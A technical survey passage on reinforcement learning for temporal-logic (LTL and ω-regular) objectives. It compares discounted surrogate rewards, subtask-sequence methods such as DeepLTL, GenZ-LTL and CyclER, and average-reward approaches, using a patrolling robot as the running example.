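This is the same sum as in the 2020 paper by Hahn and colleagues, with γ in place of ζ. Apart from a constant factor, it is also the two-discount reward with no discount between visits. The new part is an explicit error bound that doesn't require a finite environment.

A run that satisfies the formula makes infinitely many visits and collects 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). A run that fails after k visits collects (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ). Multiplying by 1 − γ puts V on the same scale as a probability, with 1 for each satisfying run and 1 − γᵏ for each failing one. Since 1 − γᵏ is never more than k log(1/γ),

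P ≤ (1 − γ)V ≤ P + log(1/γ) · O,

where P is the policy's satisfaction probability and O is the average number of accepting visits on its failing runs. Voloshin and colleagues conclude that the policy with the highest V falls short of the best possible satisfaction probability by at most

2 log(1/γ) · sup O,

where sup O is the largest value of O over all policies. (The factor of 2 is unnecessary. The left inequality holds for the best policy without any error term, so only the error of the chosen policy matters.)

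If failing runs make at most 50 visits on average, the published bound on a policy's shortfall is 1.005 with γ = 0.99, which is uninformative because the shortfall can never exceed 1. With γ = 0.9999, the bound is 0.01.

The bound is also useless if sup O is infinite, which can happen when the designer allows infinitely many policies. Suppose a robot can take a corner faster or slower, and after each visit to the charger it gets stuck for good with probability ε. It makes 1/ε visits on average and is certain to fail in the end, so its satisfaction probability is 0. Its scaled return is

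(1 − γ) / (1 − γ(1 − ε)).

With γ = 0.99, this is 0.50 for ε = 0.01 and 0.99 for ε = 0.0001. If the robot can make ε arbitrarily small but not 0, then for every γ some policies are certain to fail yet score almost 1. Voloshin and colleagues say that such policies look optimal "until the heat death of the universe".

They reply that computers have finite precision, so in practice there are finitely many policies and sup O is finite. This is true, but a finite sup O can still be enormous, and the bound may then require a γ too close to 1 to use. Whether any reward could avoid this difficulty is a general question about finite experience.

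### Satisfaction against speed

Jackermeier and Abate object that eventual discounting does not account for efficiency. For F a, it gives the same return to every policy that eventually reaches the charger, whether the trip takes ten steps or ten million. They argue that users often prefer a faster policy even if it is slightly less likely to succeed. DeepLTL therefore deliberately returns to the naive scheme of discounting every step.

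They acknowledge that the resulting policy may not have the highest satisfaction probability, and they illustrate this with the example of Voloshin and colleagues, using α = 0.99. With γ = 0.99, the certain option returns 50 and the risky one 99. The learner therefore chooses the risky option, which lowers the satisfaction probability by one percentage point but visits the accepting state twice as often, a trade many users would accept.

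But the loss is not always so small. If the certain option visits every ten steps instead of every two, then under ordinary discounting with γ = 0.99, a gamble on visiting at every step has the higher expected return whenever its chance of success is above 10.5%. The longer the certain option takes between visits, the lower the chance of success a gamble needs to beat it. Jackermeier and Abate expect their policies to keep a high satisfaction probability in general. This is reasonable when the fast way of doing a task is also fairly safe, but the reward itself does not ensure a high satisfaction probability.

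The next table compares the rewards on four behaviours, with all returns scaled between 0 and 1. Ordinary and eventual discounting use γ = 0.99, and the last column uses γB = 0.99 and γ = 0.9999.

| Behaviour | Satisfaction probability | Ordinary discounting | Eventual discounting | Two discount factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits every 10 steps forever | 1 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Waits 1,000 steps, then visits every 10 steps forever | 1 | 0.00 | 1 | 0.83 |
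| Visits at every step with probability 0.5, otherwise never | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Visits at each of the first 50 steps, then never | 0 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

Ordinary discounting ranks both certain patrols last. Eventual discounting ranks them first but gives them the same score. The two-discount reward also ranks them first, and it places the robot that starts at once above the other.

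The two-discount reward thus penalizes delay by an amount the designer can set. With these values, each extra step in a short round penalizes the robot about as much as a drop of one percentage point in satisfaction probability. With γ = 0.99999, the penalty is about a tenth as large. A designer who cares about speed could choose γ on this basis instead of pushing it as close to 1 as possible.

It is unknown how much satisfaction probability DeepLTL loses by discounting every step. Jackermeier and Abate explain how to adapt it to eventual discounting by giving the policy information about which steps of a planned sequence lead to accepting states, but they leave testing this to future work.

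### Convergence without discounting

Even if speed doesn't matter, setting γ to 1 between visits can mislead a learning algorithm. Q-learning relies on the Bellman equation, in which the value of a state is its reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Suppose the robot is trapped in a room without a charger. Its reward is always 0, so with γ = 1 the equation requires only that the room's value equal itself, which is true of any number. Bozkurt and colleagues point out that if a Q-learning program starts with all its estimates at 1, it will never lower them, and the trap will keep the same estimated value as a perfect patrol. With γ = 0.99999, the only solution is 0, and the estimates eventually fall to it.

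Xuan and Wang showed that the starting values make the difference. They studied dynamic programming, which updates the estimates for all states at once from known transition probabilities, for a fixed policy. If all the estimates start at 0, those for dead ends stay at 0, which is correct. Everywhere else the robot has some chance of reaching an accepting state, where the discount γB applies, so the error shrinks over several updates even if it doesn't shrink at each one. After k updates, the largest error is at most

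(1 − (1 − γB)εᵐ)^⌊k/(m+1)⌋

times the largest true value. Here ε is a lower bound on the transition probabilities that are not zero, and m is the number of non-accepting states outside the dead ends.

This guarantees convergence, but it may be very slow. With ε = 0.5, m = 10 and γB = 0.99, the bound takes about 780,000 updates to halve. The actual error may shrink much faster, since the bound is for the worst arrangement of states. The result also doesn't cover Q-learning, which estimates values from samples while its policy is changing.

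### Choosing the parameters

Most of these guarantees say that a good enough parameter exists, without saying what it is. Shao and Kwiatkowska tried to calculate one. In their version each accepting visit earns at most U, and the discount there is 1 minus the reward. If every visit earns exactly U, this is the two-discount reward with γB = 1 − U. They recommend

U = 1/C and γ = 1 − 1/(C·N + D),

where

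- C is the expected number of accepting visits before a run reaches a dead end,
- D is the expected number of non-accepting states before it settles into a part of the environment where it satisfies the task, and
- N is the expected number of steps between visits once it is there.

In their example, C and D are at most 10 and N is 1, so U = 0.1 and γ = 0.95 are enough.

A learner does not know C, D and N in advance. Shao and Kwiatkowska suggest bounding C and D by |S|/p and N by |S|, where |S| is the number of states and p is the smallest nonzero transition probability. With 100 states and p = 0.1, this gives U = 0.001 and γ = 0.99999, so even a small environment can require discounts very close to 1.

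For some environments the bound on C is still far too low. Suppose the robot falls into a dead end only after losing ten fair coin tosses in a row, and returns to the charger whenever it wins one. It visits the charger 1,024 times on average before it fails, but the suggested bound, with 11 states and p = 0.5, is 22.

Their experiments are more informative about ordinary practice because they used PRISM, a model checker, to calculate each learned policy's exact satisfaction probability, instead of judging policies by the rewards collected. On the task whose easy visits lead to a dead end, the defaults U = 0.1 and γ = 0.99 produced the optimal policy, but raising U to 0.5 or lowering γ to 0.9 did not. The more cautious values U = 0.01 and γ = 0.995 did no harm, which suggests that a designer can choose cautious values on small problems.

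Shao and Kwiatkowska also increase the reward with the number of visits. Early visits, which may lead to a dead end, receive a small reward, and later ones receive up to U. Because the discount at each visit is still 1 minus the reward for that visit, the total cannot exceed 1.

Setting the discounts closer to 1 as a precaution slows learning. Dynamic programming is guaranteed to halve its error in about 69 updates with γ = 0.99, but in about 69,000 with γ = 0.99999. The reward for each visit also shrinks, and a learner that works from samples has to detect these smaller rewards against random variation. On their first grid task, Bozkurt and colleagues used 100,000 episodes of 100 steps, or ten million steps for a product with only 80 states. Those episodes are also far shorter than the 100,000 steps or so over which γ = 0.99999 gives rewards substantial weight, so the result depends on how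 the learner treats the state in which an episode stops.

Voloshin and colleagues, like Shao and Kwiatkowska, learn from less experience by reusing each step as if it had started in all the other automaton states. Adalat and colleagues do much the same for LTLf.

The robot had to avoid holes on a slippery eight-by-eight grid and keep returning to one of two camps. With the reused steps, Shao and Kwiatkowska's learner reached the optimal policy after about 150,000 training steps. The frontier method, the random ending and the original two-discount reward had barely begun to converge after 1.2 million steps.

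## Training an endless task as a series of finite subtasks

All the rewards in the previous section depend on accepting visits, and a robot exploring at random may take a very long time to make its first one. Another approach keeps GF a ∧ GF b as the task at run time but trains the robot on finite pieces of it, such as "go to the charger, then to the checkpoint".

This can work because the automaton is finite. An accepting run visits accepting states infinitely often, and there are only finitely many, so it visits at least one of them, say q, infinitely often. The run therefore contains a path from the initial state to q and a path from q back to q. Following the first path once and then repeating the second forever also gives an accepting run, so a robot that does this satisfies the formula.

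The environment determines which loops the robot can follow. The three-state patrol automaton has two loops through its accepting state q₂. In one, the robot leaves the checkpoint (q₂ to q₀), reaches the charger (q₁) and returns to the checkpoint. The other goes directly from q₂ to q₁, so the robot would have to be at the charger one step after being at the checkpoint, which is impossible if the rooms are ten steps apart.

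### Learning to follow sequences

Jackermeier and Abate built DeepLTL on these loops. They train one policy before anyone has chosen a formula. When a formula arrives, the program builds its LDBA and then works as follows:

1. It searches from the current automaton state for every path that reaches an accepting state and then returns to a state already on the path.
2. It turns each path into a sequence of things to reach and avoid. At each automaton state, the robot should reach an input that leads to the next state on the path and avoid inputs that lead to any other state. Inputs that leave the state unchanged are neither.
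3. It repeats the loop until the sequence contains k accepting visits, and cuts it off there.
4. It picks the sequence with the highest learned value from the robot's current position, follows it until the automaton changes state, and then chooses again.

For the patrol, the search from q₀ finds two paths:

| Path | In q₀ | In q₁ | In q₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| q₀, q₁, q₂, then back to q₀ | reach {a} | reach {b} | reach ∅ or {b}, avoid {a} |
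| q₀, q₁, q₂, then back to q₁ | reach {a} | reach {b} | reach {a}, avoid ∅ and {b} |

With k = 2, the first path gives "charger, checkpoint, anywhere but the charger, charger, checkpoint". The third element is satisfied automatically, since the robot can't be at the charger one step after the checkpoint.

Each training episode starts with a random sequence. The robot gets 1 for completing it, −1 for meeting something it should avoid, and 0 for every other step. Either of the first two outcomes ends the episode. Jackermeier and Abate start with short sequences and move on to harder ones when the policy does well enough. In LetterWorld, a seven-by-seven grid of letters, the policy must reach a 95% success rate to leave the first stage, and the longest training sequences have three elements.

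The learned values rule out the impossible loop. Suppose the robot starts at the charger and γ is 0.99. On the first path, it reaches the checkpoint for the second time at step 30, which is worth 0.99³⁰, or 0.74. On the second path, it would fail right after its first visit to the checkpoint, so its best option is to never go there, which is worth 0. A robot with accurate values therefore chooses the first path.

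Each time the automaton changes state at run time, the program gives the robot a new sequence with k accepting visits still ahead. If k is greater than one, the robot never reaches the end of a sequence, so the finite sequence only sets how far ahead the policy looks.

DeepLTL avoids an input only if the best sequence available after it has a much lower value than the current one. In the experiments, the threshold was a drop of 0.4. Avoiding every input that leads off the chosen path can be too strict, because some of those inputs may be harmless or even helpful.

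Jackermeier and Abate point out that as k grows, the chosen sequence maximises a lower bound on their objective, the discounted number of accepting visits. But the bound also shrinks towards zero. In the example, the first path has a value of 0.74 with k = 2, about 0.02 with k = 20 and 0.00005 with k = 50. A learned estimate is unlikely to be accurate enough to compare values that small. Even with k = 2, the patrol sequence has five elements, more than any training sequence in LetterWorld.

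The policy seems to handle longer sequences. It succeeded 98% of the time when it had to reach twelve letters in order, and 95% of the time when it had to reach six letters and avoid another letter before reaching each one.

The same approach handles FG a. After the jump in the LDBA, the sequence repeats "reach a, avoid everything else" at every step. In ZoneEnv, where a simulated robot drives among coloured regions, the robot stayed in the blue region for an average of 563 steps after the jump.

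### One subgoal at a time

*One Subgoal at a Time* (Guo, Işık et al., 2025) argues against conditioning the policy on whole sequences, because a new formula can produce sequences unlike any in training. Its method, GenZ-LTL, similarly extracts reach-and-avoid subgoals from a Büchi automaton but gives the policy only the current one. In the patrol example, the policy alternates between "reach the charger" and "reach the checkpoint", regardless of how many rounds it has done or has left.

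This also makes the learning problem smaller. If the sensors for different colours work alike, "reach blue, avoid green" and "reach yellow, avoid magenta" are the same problem with different labels. GenZ-LTL therefore gives the policy one set of distance readings for the region to reach and another for all the regions to avoid, which records the shortest distance to any of them in each direction.

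The two methods also handle avoidance differently. DeepLTL's training reward is discounted, so it can favour a fast, risky route over a slow, safe one, despite the −1 penalty for a violation.

Guo and colleagues make avoidance a constraint instead. They define a function h that is positive in forbidden states, and train a second value function to estimate the highest value of h the robot will encounter. The policy maximises its reward subject to avoiding violations where the robot can avoid them, and otherwise minimises the worst violation. At run time, the program uses both value functions to choose among the available subgoals.

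Some subgoals turn out to be impossible. One test asked the robot to reach either a spot that was both blue and green or a magenta region, without entering yellow first. The blue and green regions did not overlap, but they were closer than the magenta one, so the robot usually tried for them first. GenZ-LTL switches to the next best subgoal when the current one has taken somewhat longer than the slowest subgoal took at the end of training. The methods it was compared with had no such rule and tended to get stuck.

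### Reusing experience in a single task

With only one formula to learn, a designer can keep the reward for accepting visits and make better use of each episode. Voloshin and colleagues do this with LTL-guided counterfactual experience replay. The environment's dynamics are unknown, but the automaton is fully known, so the learner can compute what any recorded step would have done from any automaton state.

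Suppose the patrol robot walks into the checkpoint before it has been to the charger. The automaton stays in q₀ and the reward is 0. The program stores that step, along with two relabelled copies:

- from q₁, the same step leads to q₂ and earns a reward of 1;
- from q₂, it leads to q₀ and earns 0.

The robot has learned that entering the checkpoint earns a reward once it has been to the charger, although it has never done the two in that order. If it reaches the charger in a later episode, Q-learning can combine the two experiences. The program also adds a copy for every jump the automaton allows, since a jump changes nothing in the environment.

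Q-learning can learn from each step separately, but policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly using the rewards that follow each action, need whole episodes. For the latter, Voloshin and colleagues rerun the automaton over the recorded episode from every possible starting state, and add further copies of the episode for every point where the automaton could have jumped.

They tested the method on tasks that included two small grid worlds, a point moving on a plane (FlatWorld) and a simulated car that had to keep circling a track. Relabelling improved learning substantially over the same algorithms without it. But it can only reuse experience the robot already has, so if the robot has never entered the checkpoint, no relabelled step contains the reward.

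### Paying for progress round the loop

*LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay* (Shah, Voloshin et al., 2025) addresses that gap by rewarding each step around the automaton's loop. Its method, CyclER, first lists every path without unnecessary detours, both from the initial state to an accepting state and from one accepting state to the next. It then assigns a reward of 1/n to each transition on a path with n transitions.

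After an episode, the program splits the record at each visit to an accepting state. For each piece, it calculates the reward that every listed route would have given and uses the route with the highest reward. The last piece receives some reward even if it is unfinished.

In the patrol, the robot first goes to the charger and then to the checkpoint, and it receives a reward of 1/2 for reaching each. After that, the possible loop has three transitions, so the robot receives 1/3 each for leaving the checkpoint, reaching the charger and returning to the checkpoint. The impossible loop would give only 1/2 for this round, so the program doesn't use it. If the episode ends at the charger, the robot receives 2/3 for the unfinished round.

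Each transition gives a reward only once between visits to accepting states. Otherwise, in some automata, a robot could collect rewards forever by repeating a loop with no accepting state. The policy has to observe which transitions have already given a reward.

Impossible routes can still distort the reward for an unfinished subtask. In Shah and colleagues' main example, the robot must keep visiting red, green and yellow regions, and one route in the automaton requires it to be in green and yellow at once, which it can't do. That route has two transitions, so visiting red alone gives a reward of 1/2. Visiting green next raises the total only to 2/3.

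A finished round always pays 1 in total, just as an accepting visit does without CyclER. With eventual discounting, which doesn't discount the time between visits, the two rewards therefore differ only in the unfinished last piece. Shah and colleagues use this to prove that the scaled return is within ε of the satisfaction probability if

γ ≥ (1 − ε)^(1/(M+1)),

where M bounds how late failing runs make their last accepting visit. For ε = 0.01 and M = 1,000, γ must be about 0.99999. The discount factors listed for their experiments are 0.98 and 0.99, so the guarantee says little about the policies they trained.

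Where distances are available, CyclER can also reward the agent for approaching the next target. The reward is the change in robustness from one step to the next, divided by the largest possible range and by the number of transitions in the route. If distances range up to 20 metres, moving one metre closer to the charger on the first trip earns 1/40. The program evaluates only the next transition's condition, at single states, so the score doesn't collapse to the last step as the robustness of GF a does. However, the proof covers only the fixed rewards. With the distance-based rewards, a round between distant rooms earns more than one between neighbouring rooms.

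### The CyclER experiments

Shah and colleagues made the problem harder by adding a second reward unrelated to the formula. In FlatWorld, the robot had to keep visiting three regions while avoiding a fourth, and could collect bonuses elsewhere. In ZonesEnv, it had to keep visiting four regions, with small penalties for entering hazards. In ButtonsEnv, it had to keep pressing two buttons while avoiding moving obstacles, and could collect bonuses elsewhere. Training episodes lasted 120 steps in FlatWorld, 700 in ZonesEnv and 750 in ButtonsEnv.

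The experiments compared CyclER with counterfactual replay, with and without the second reward, and with two robustness rewards: the end-of-episode score from *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards* and a score over partial windows of the episode. Training used five random seeds, and the best policies then ran in longer episodes to leave time for repeated visits. The table gives the average number of accepting visits per episode.

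| Method | FlatWorld | ZonesEnv | ButtonsEnv |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyclER | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Counterfactual replay | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Counterfactual replay, no second reward | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Robustness of whole episode | not tested | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Robustness over windows | not tested | 0.0 | 0.0 |

CyclER used the version with distances in ZonesEnv and ButtonsEnv. The two robustness rewards failed there, which suggests that distances don't help much unless something also tracks which target comes next.

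CyclER's advantage came partly from the second reward, which drew the other learners away from the task. On an easier FlatWorld task with two regions to visit and no bonuses, counterfactual replay also succeeded consistently, although CyclER learned faster and scored higher. CyclER needed the right balance between the two rewards. In FlatWorld, it made no accepting visits with a formula weight of 100 or 200, and about two with a weight of 300 or 400.

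Shah and colleagues conclude that their policies can repeat accepting loops indefinitely, but an average of about two visits is weak evidence for that. It shows that the policies often did more than finish the task once, which the other methods rarely managed.

The method also has drawbacks. The list of routes can get long, as in ZonesEnv, where the automaton has only eight states but 44 minimal routes between accepting visits. When a formula has few intermediate steps, as FG a does, CyclER without distances gives the same reward as earlier methods.

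### When one round leads to another

Shah and colleagues describe one FlatWorld policy, trained with counterfactual replay, that visited all the regions once, then turned back and made no clear progress towards a second round. The policy had not learned to continue, although it was possible to do so.

In other cases the robot ends the round somewhere it can't continue from. Repeating a finite subtask satisfies GF a ∧ GF b only if each round ends in a position from which the robot can complete another round and end in such a position again. If the robot can always retrace its steps, every position qualifies. The robot can more or less do this in LetterWorld, whose edges wrap around, and in ZoneEnv, apart from its walls and any forbidden regions. Good results in these environments therefore don't show how a method would handle one-way doors.

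Suppose the patrol robot is at the checkpoint and there are two chargers. One is five steps away, at the bottom of a ramp too steep to climb. The other is 20 steps away on the same floor. If the robot is rewarded only for reaching a charger, the near one is worth 0.99⁵, or 0.95, and the far one is worth 0.82. The robot therefore rolls down the ramp, completes its subgoal and can never return to the checkpoint. Switching subgoals doesn't help, because the only one left is to reach the checkpoint.

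Choosing a better path through the automaton would not have prevented this, since both chargers produce the same input, {a}. The policy itself has to be conditioned on the checkpoint coming next, as DeepLTL's is. For "charger, then checkpoint", the ramp has a value of 0 and the far charger has a value of 0.99⁴⁰, or 0.67.

Guo and colleagues acknowledge that solving subgoals greedily can miss a way to satisfy the formula. They suggest trying other orders of subgoals if the robot can be reset in the same environment. Their training helps with less severe problems, because when the robot completes a subgoal, the same episode continues with a new one, so the robot practises starting from wherever it finished the last one.

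Looking ahead also helped on a finite task tested by Jackermeier and Abate. The robot had to reach green or yellow without touching blue, in a layout that made green the dangerous choice. Their method, DeepLTL, succeeded in 79.6% of runs, compared with 9.2% for GCRL-LTL, an earlier method that ignores such constraints when choosing subgoals.

But a fixed look-ahead can also be too short. Suppose a one-way door leads to an annex where a round takes only four steps, but the annex's charger stops working after ten charges. A round in the main building takes 40 steps. With k = 3, the annex is worth 0.99¹², or 0.89, and the main building 0.30, so the robot goes through the door. It would have to look eleven rounds ahead to detect the charger's failure, but with that look-ahead the main building is worth only 0.01, which is hard to tell apart from the annex's 0.

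The objectives of counterfactual replay and CyclER have no such cut-off, because the value of going through the door includes all later rounds. Both methods still need a discount factor close enough to 1, and enough experience of the annex for the agent to learn that the charger fails.

Even without traps, small risks add up over many rounds. Guo and colleagues tested GenZ-LTL in ZoneEnv with episodes ten times as long as in training. In one task, the robot had to keep visiting blue and green while staying out of yellow and magenta. It committed a violation in 7% of episodes and averaged 55 accepting visits in the rest. If every round carries the same risk, that risk is about 0.13%. At that rate, half of all runs would fail within about 525 rounds, and the probability of satisfying the specification over an endless run would be 0. If most violations instead came from a few difficult layouts,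 the robot might continue for much longer in the others.

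## Dropping episodes and optimising average reward

The surrogate rewards and subtasks described so far all rely on training in episodes. In *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, Kazemi, Perez and colleagues argue that this is a mistake. A patrol has no natural end, so they train the robot in one continuous run without resets and judge it by its long-run average reward per step.

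### Average reward

The average reward of a policy is

lim inf, as N → ∞, of (1/N) · E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_(N−1)].

The definition uses a lower limit because running averages may never converge. In a finite environment, some optimal policies have running averages that do converge, and for these the lower limit is an ordinary limit.

Suppose each accepting visit earns a reward of 1. A robot that reaches the charger every ten steps averages 0.1 per step. If it first wanders for 1,000 steps without charging, its average after N steps is about 0.1 − 100/N, which still tends to 0.1. In general, the first m steps can change the average after N steps by at most m/N, which goes to 0 as N grows. Likewise, the first m steps don't affect whether a run satisfies GF a.

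| Behaviour | Satisfaction probability | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Visits every 10 steps forever | 1 | 0.1 |
| Waits 1,000 steps, then visits every 10 steps forever | 1 | 0.1 |
| Visits at each of the first 50 steps, then never | 0 | 0 |
| Visits at every step with probability 0.5, otherwise never | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Patrols in rounds of 10 steps, 100 steps, 1,000 steps and so on | 1 | 0 |

The average ranks the first three behaviours correctly, which ordinary discounting does not. But it scores the gamble in the fourth row higher than a guaranteed patrol, and it gives the slowing patrol in the last row the same score as a robot that gives up. The average measures how often the robot returns, whereas GF a only requires that it keeps returning.

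### Absolute liveness and communicating environments

Kazemi and colleagues avoid the fourth row's problem by restricting both the task and the environment.

The task must be an absolute liveness property. This means that some trace satisfies it, and that adding any finite prefix to a satisfying trace gives another satisfying trace. A satisfiable LTL formula φ is an absolute liveness property exactly when it is equivalent to F φ. GF a, FG a, F a and the patrol task all qualify. The formula a ∨ F b does not, although it is a liveness property. A trace that starts with a and never contains b satisfies it, but the same trace no longer does after adding a first step where neither a nor b holds.

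Safety requirements do not qualify either. If the patrol robot must also keep out of the stairwell, a single early step into it violates the specification, whatever the robot does afterwards. Kazemi and colleagues point out that one can always replace φ with F φ, which allows the robot to enter the stairwell any finite number of times. A robot that learns by trial and error in a single run may not be able to do better, but F φ is a weaker requirement than the one the designer wrote.

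The environment must be communicating, meaning that the robot can reach every state from every other state under some policy. Then the highest achievable probability of satisfying an absolute liveness property is either 0 or 1. If the robot can patrol forever in some part of the building, it can reach that part from anywhere by trying as often as it needs to. The gamble in the table could not arise, because the robot could lose it only by entering a place it can't leave.

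### Restoring the way back

Learning algorithms for average reward usually need the whole product of environment and automaton to be communicating, and the automaton can prevent this. Kazemi and colleagues give the example (FG a) ∨ (FG ¬a), which requires the robot eventually either to stay at the charger for good or to stay away from it for good. The automaton has one accepting state for each option, and a run that has visited one can't visit the other. The product is therefore not communicating, even though the robot can still move anywhere in the building.

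FG a alone causes a similar problem. While exploring, the robot may make the jump that commits it to staying at the charger and then step off. The automaton can no longer accept, so the robot gets no reward for the rest of its only run. In episodic training, the next reset would have fixed this.

Kazemi and colleagues therefore build a reward machine with the same states as the Büchi automaton and an extra action. The action returns the automaton to its initial state but leaves the robot where it is. The rewards are:

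- 1 for each accepting transition,
- c, a negative number, for each use of the reset action,
- 0 otherwise.

The robot can now get from one product state to another by walking back to where it started, resetting the automaton, and following a path from there. The reset is valid because the formula is absolutely live, which means that if the trace after the last reset satisfies the formula, the whole trace does too.

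The reset penalty c matters because a robot that resets forever may never satisfy the specification. Suppose the task is (FG a) ∨ (GF b), and the charger ejects the robot after a few steps, so the robot can satisfy the task only by visiting the checkpoint repeatedly. Visiting it every ten steps earns an average reward of 0.1 per step. The robot could instead repeat a twelve-step cycle, collecting nine rewards at the charger before being ejected and resetting the automaton. With c = −1, this cycle averages 8/12, or about 0.67, so the learner chooses it. Visiting the checkpoint has the higher average only if c is below −7.8.

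A large enough penalty always works. If a policy keeps resetting with long-run frequency p, its average reward is at most pc + (1 − p). Among such policies that choose actions from the current product state alone, p has a positive lower bound p_min. If c is below −1/p_min, these policies all have a negative average, so a policy that eventually stops resetting does better because its average is at least 0. Among the policies that stop, the one with the highest average makes accepting visits forever with probability 1, if any policy can.

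The designer doesn't know p_min in advance. If some policy resets once every 10,000 steps, the proof requires c to be below −10,000. Choosing c therefore raises the same difficulty as choosing a discount factor, although a smaller penalty may work in practice.

The proof also doesn't cover policies with unlimited memory. For FG a, a robot could stay at the charger for one step and reset, then for two steps and reset, then for three, and so on. The resets become so rare that they don't affect the long-run average reward, so the robot earns the same average as if it had stayed forever, even though it violates FG a.

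### Learning in one run

Kazemi and colleagues train with Differential Q-learning, an existing algorithm that keeps a running estimate r̄ of the average reward. After taking action u in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in s′, it calculates

δ = r − r̄ + max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, u),

where Q is the table of estimated action values. It then moves Q(s, u) and r̄ a small amount in the direction of δ. If the robot visits the charger every ten steps, r̄ settles at 0.1. Each visit then counts as +0.9 and each of the nine other steps as −0.1, so a round adds up to 0 and the values stay finite without discounting.

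The experiments used ten communicating environments with between 4 and 2,592 states. The baselines were Q-learning with two of the discounted surrogates: the random ending of Hahn and colleagues, and the two discount factors of Bozkurt and colleagues.

In the first test, no method had resets. Kazemi and colleagues drew 200 random parameter settings for each method and environment and trained with each setting for ten million steps. In many environments, every setting of the baselines produced a policy with satisfaction probability 0. The average-reward method always had some settings that produced a policy with probability 1, though many of its other settings did not.

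In the second test, the baselines were again trained in episodes, and Kazemi and colleagues tuned all three methods by hand until a model checker confirmed that the learned policies were optimal. The average-reward method, still trained without resets, was fastest in three environments, slowest in three, and in between or tied in the rest. It took 1.0 second on a 16-state grid, against 20.2 and 9.9 for the baselines, and 16.4 seconds on a 1,296-state grid, against 3.5 and 3.1.

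In the first test, the average-reward method differs from the baselines both in its criterion and in having an action that resets the automaton. A discounted learner with the same action might also have worked without episodes, so the results are better evidence for the reset action than for average reward. All the environments were small enough to store the values in a table, and Kazemi and colleagues leave neural networks to future work.

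### A reward for every ω-regular property

*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (Le, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) removes the restrictions on the task and on getting back to earlier states. Its translation into average reward covers every ω-regular property and works in any finite environment. The ω-regular properties are those that some Büchi automaton recognises, and they include everything expressible in LTL. Earlier work had shown that no such translation into discounted rewards exists and had left average reward as an open problem.

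The paper first proves that a reward based only on the current state, action and next state cannot work, even for a recurrence property. In a version of its example, a robot at a junction can head for a charger where it can stay forever, but it may fall into a pit on the way. Alternatively, it can wait beside a door that opens now and then, go through, charge once and come back.

If the bold option never fails and the door never opens, the reward must favour the bold option, so a step at the charger must earn more than a step of waiting. If instead the bold option fails very occasionally and the door opens very rarely, the patient robot satisfies GF a with certainty but spends nearly all its time waiting, so the bold option still has the higher average reward. The designer has to choose the reward without knowing which of these environments the robot is in.

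The solution is to reward the robot for following a route that guarantees its return. Almost every run in a finite product eventually settles into an end component, a set of states and actions within which the robot can stay forever and reach every state from every other. If we know which transitions can occur, a program can find the accepting end components, where a run that visits every state infinitely often satisfies the specification.

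Suppose such a component contains a charger and a place to wait. If every step inside it were rewarded, the robot could collect the full reward by waiting forever and never charging. Le and colleagues therefore use components with exactly one prescribed action in each state. Following these actions takes the robot through all the component's states again and again. The robot receives a reward of 1 at each step while it follows them and nothing once it deviates.

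Every run now averages either 1 or 0. A prescribed round averages 1 whether it takes ten steps or a thousand, so the frequency of visits no longer affects the score. A gamble that leads to such a round half the time averages 0.5 in expectation.

A learner does not know in advance which transitions can occur, so it can't tell which components are real. The reward machine therefore records every transition seen so far and calculates the components from those. The robot may have completed a hundred rounds without falling through a corridor whose floor gives way once in a thousand crossings. At that point the calculated component includes the corridor, and the machine rewards the route. After the first fall, the record includes a transition that leads out of the component, so the machine stops rewarding that route unless the robot finds a way back.

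Remembering is enough because, if the robot repeats an action forever, every transition that can follow it will eventually occur with probability 1. A mistaken component can therefore earn reward only for a finite time, which doesn't affect the long-run average.

The guarantee also covers near-optimal policies. Le and colleagues prove that a policy's average reward never exceeds its satisfaction probability, and that the two have the same best value. A policy whose average reward is within 0.01 of the best therefore has a satisfaction probability within 0.01 of the best.

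The drawback is that the machine can be very large. With 40 possible transitions in the product, there are 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, sets of transitions it might have to store. If the designer knows which transitions are possible, even without knowing how likely they are, the machine needs only about as many states as the automaton.

To learn the best policy, Le and colleagues solve a sequence of discounted problems. In round k, the discount factor is 1 − 1/k, the allowed error is 1/k, and the learning algorithm fails with probability at most 1/k². These bounds have a finite sum (about 1.64), so with probability 1 the algorithm fails in only finitely many rounds, and from some round on every policy it produces is optimal. But there is no way to tell when that round has arrived, and no bound on how long it takes.

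The algorithm also needs a simulator of the environment, and Kazemi and colleagues describe its setting as episodic. A designer can therefore use average reward without giving up resets.

### Frequency against recurrence

Le and colleagues' reward machine is built for a particular set of states and actions, and it only has to give the best policies the highest average reward. Scoring every trace correctly is harder. *Probabilistic Weighted Automata* (Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger, 2009) considers automata that give a weight at each step and score a trace by its long-run average weight. No such automaton, even a nondeterministic one, gives 1 to every trace that satisfies GF a and 0 to every other trace.

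The reason is that a trace in which *a* never occurs must average 0, whatever state the automaton starts from. If *a* occurs once every *j* steps, then for large enough *j* the stretches without *a* bring the average below 1, even though the trace satisfies GF *a*.

Random transitions solve the problem in essentially the same way as Hahn and colleagues' random ending. Each *a* moves the automaton, with probability 1/2, to a state that earns a reward of 1 forever.

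In a finite environment, if the policy has finite memory, a reward for each visit separates runs that satisfy GF a from runs that fail it. The environment and the policy together form a finite Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on the current one. A run eventually settles into a set of states that it keeps visiting forever, each with a positive long-run frequency. The average reward is positive if that set contains the charger and 0 otherwise. The slowing patrol doesn't meet the finite-memory condition because it has to count ever longer rounds.

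A positive average can still be tiny. If the charger's door opens once in a million steps, a robot that uses every opening satisfies GF a but averages no more than 0.000001, and a learner will struggle to distinguish this from 0.

In an infinite environment, even a robot that never delays can have an average reward of 0. Suppose the first delivery takes 1 step, the second takes 2 more, the third takes 3 more, and so on. After a million steps the robot has made about 1,400 deliveries, and after 100 million about 14,000. Its average reward per step tends to 0 even though it never stops making deliveries.

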